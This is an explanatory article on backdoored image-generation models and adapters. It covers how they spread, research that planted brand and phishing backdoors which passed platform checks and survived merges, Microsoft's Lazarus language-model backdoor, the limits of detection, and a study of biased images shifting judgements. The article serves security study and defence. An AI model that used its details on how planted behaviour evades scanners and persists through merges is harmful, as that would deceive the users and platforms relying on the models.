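A backdoor's reach depends heavily on which model contains it. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so a new upload from an unknown account would probably reach few people. But users increasingly get models from intermediaries. Independent developers, many of whom adapt and redistribute other people's base models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

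Removing a model from one site may not stop it from spreading either. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Nobody claims that these models contained backdoors, but users could re-upload a backdoored model in the same way.

### Malicious code and learned behaviour

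Some model files can attack the computer that loads them. These attacks usually use the pickle format, the default for weights in the widely used PyTorch software, because loading a pickle file can run code. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about a hundred models with malicious functions on Hugging Face, according to a BleepingComputer report that SoylentNews reposted. Some could give an attacker lasting access to the user's machine. The report also calls this a backdoor, but it is unrelated to the images a model generates. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still describes pickle files as a danger to people who download models.

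A backdoor that changes pictures requires altered weights but no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between code and weights for language models, which in effect learn a conditional instruction. When a language model controls a computer, learned behaviour can still lead to malicious code, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model files can cause this in coding agents. An image generator produces only a picture, so security software has nothing to block.

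Platforms mostly scan for malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through ClamAV, a virus scanner, each time someone uploads a change. The site also lists the software components that a pickle file imports, according to its *Pickle Scanning*. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a ClamAV scan for model files. A smaller site, Arc en Ciel, blocks pickle files from normal delivery and prefers safetensors, a format for storing weights. These are sensible precautions against malicious code, but a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored text encoder.

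Chen and colleagues (not the team behind TrojDiff) tested whether altered adapters would pass the checks at Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese platform. They planted one backdoor for a brand and another for an invented phishing website. Both platforms accepted the adapters. The researchers found that the platforms check preview images and look for copies of existing files, but don't inspect the weights for hidden behaviour. On Civitai's own generation service, the target appeared in 85% to 100% of pictures made with the trigger, depending on the adapter. The brand also appeared in 4% to 9% of pictures made without the trigger, and in up to 24% with a different sampler, so a regular user might have noticed it.

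Chen and colleagues kept these adapters private and deleted them afterwards. The test therefore shows that such a file can get onto a platform, but not that people would choose it or that it would stay there. They make no claim about later rescans or complaints from users. In a pilot, variants of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within a day. The variants were presumably harmless, since the researchers report that no poisoned adapter was public. Both platforms acknowledged the findings but didn't describe any plans to respond.

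Users often merge adapters and share the result, which can spread a backdoor. On Civitai, both backdoors still worked in every triggered test picture after five merges with harmless adapters, each at equal weight. In another test, the phishing backdoor's success rate fell to 29.4% when the researchers gave the harmless adapter 1.5 times the weight. The rate was 72.8% when the prompt also included the words that activate the two adapters' normal styles.

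### No confirmed case

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a content-steering backdoor in a publicly distributed image model. The examples in the literature are backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

Microsoft researchers built a backdoor called Lazarus in a language model by changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the company has not seen attackers use it. An intruder would need to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account or storage system. Companies keep image models in the same kinds of places, so an intruder could reach their weights the same way.

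Findings about poisoned data carry over less easily from code models to image models. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, argues that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the training data, and cites a code model that needed only about 20 in 450,000. But the attack that made Stable Diffusion copy unseen pictures became much weaker when the same number of poisoned images was mixed with more clean data.

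The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none exist. Security companies found the malicious pickle files because they were scanning for them. To find a planted bias, someone would have to generate many pictures with an uploaded model and count what appears in them, and none of the platform checks described above does this. Users are unlikely to report a bias in details their prompts didn't specify. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems for the think tank IAPS, adds that victims are reluctant to publicise attacks, so the most successful ones may never become public.

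Routine counting would also be slow. At the speed of the T2IShield tests, making five pictures for each of 2,000 single words would take about 39 hours for one adapter, and would not cover word pairs. The tester would also lack a proper baseline. An adapter is meant to change what a model draws, so a difference from the base model does not prove there is a backdoor, and there is usually no clean version of the adapter for comparison.

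Odd trigger words do not help identify backdoored adapters, because legitimate adapters have them too. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that a large share of the trigger words on Civitai are not valid English words. Training records are little more useful. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to find adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large platform. Only 21% had detailed training records. Among 13,224 of these, 22 combined a rare trigger with regularization, a pattern that a backdoor might leave. People also use rare words for ordinary personalization, so the 22 are not confirmed backdoors. The search would also have missed a trigger made of common words, such as "doctor" and "reading".

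None of this makes undetected cases likely, because there are easier ways to spread slanted pictures. Anyone can generate and post them, and the owner of an image service can rewrite its users' prompts. A backdoor is worth the effort mainly to someone who wants other people to produce the pictures without knowing it.

### Tracing a model to its source

Microsoft recommends comparing every model with its declared base model before use and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while neurons implanted by a method like Lazarus appear as large changes in a few places. Help Net Security quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights.

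Comparing an image model with its official release works best when the file is supposed to be an exact copy. If someone downloads Stable Diffusion from an unofficial account, any difference from the official release is a reason to reject it. The comparison is much less useful for a fine-tuned model, which should differ from its base. Naseh and colleagues planted their biases with the ordinary training loss, so the changes to the weights would probably be as broad as those from harmless fine-tuning.

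Microsoft also suggests having AI agents look for suspicious weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. Results for image adapters support his caution. Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a detector that examines an adapter's weights, on 50 poisoned and 50 harmless adapters. The best versions caught all the poisoned ones, but their 84% accuracy implies they also flagged 32% of the harmless ones. For targets missing from the training data, the false-alarm rate was at least 44%. Even at 32%, scanning 63,288 harmless adapters would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

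Chen and colleagues want platforms to record which adapters went into each merged one, and to test uploads for unusual behaviour. Microsoft advises platforms to scan uploads and warn users that third-party models can be unsafe, though its advice is about language-model agents. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary. A record of origin would help a platform trace and remove adapters derived from a known bad one, but it wouldn't show that the first upload was clean.

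### Do biased pictures change what people think?

The closest evidence comes from a study of an unaltered model. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although men of any race make up only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

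Participants first looked at six faces at a time, one from each group in the table, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager, repeating this 100 times. One group of participants then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group saw fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task. The experiment had 100 participants, probably 50 in each group, judging by the percentages.

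| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The share of choices going to White men rose by 5.8 percentage points after participants viewed the AI pictures and fell by 1.1 points after they viewed the fractals. The gap of about 7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 13 points, so the effect could be very small or fairly large. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

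The study is good evidence that briefly viewing skewed pictures can shift an immediate judgement. However, participants knew that the pictures showed AI-generated financial managers, and then answered the same question again, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint. The control group saw no managers. A group that saw a balanced set would have shown more clearly how much the skew itself mattered. The task also measured guesses about who does a job, which may not affect how people treat job applicants.

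In another of the experiments, 120 people worked with algorithms to estimate what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. One algorithm's answers were about 25 percentage points too high on average, and working with it raised people's own estimates by about two points. People thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than this biased one, although Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. People may therefore underestimate how much a biased system affects them, but this algorithm gave numerical answers, not pictures.

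A backdoor's effect on viewers would depend on how much the output differs from the clean model's and how often they see the altered images. The doctor backdoor changed the output greatly, but mainly for prompts with both trigger words. Outside a laboratory, viewers would see those images mixed with photographs and the output of other models. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, so even a popular backdoored model might produce only a small share of the images anyone sees.

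Backdoors that insert brands may also influence viewers through the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. A new logo might benefit, but a few more sightings would probably add little for a brand as familiar as Coca-Cola. The experiments on BAGM and Silent Branding measured how often brands appeared in pictures, not whether viewers came to prefer them.

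No one appears to have published a test of whether seeing a backdoored model's pictures in ordinary use changes people's attitudes or choices. Researchers could give one group a backdoored generator for their normal work and another group the clean model, then ask both about doctors or brands some weeks later. If the effect were a fifth as large as the one in the financial-manager experiment, the study would need about 1,850 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.
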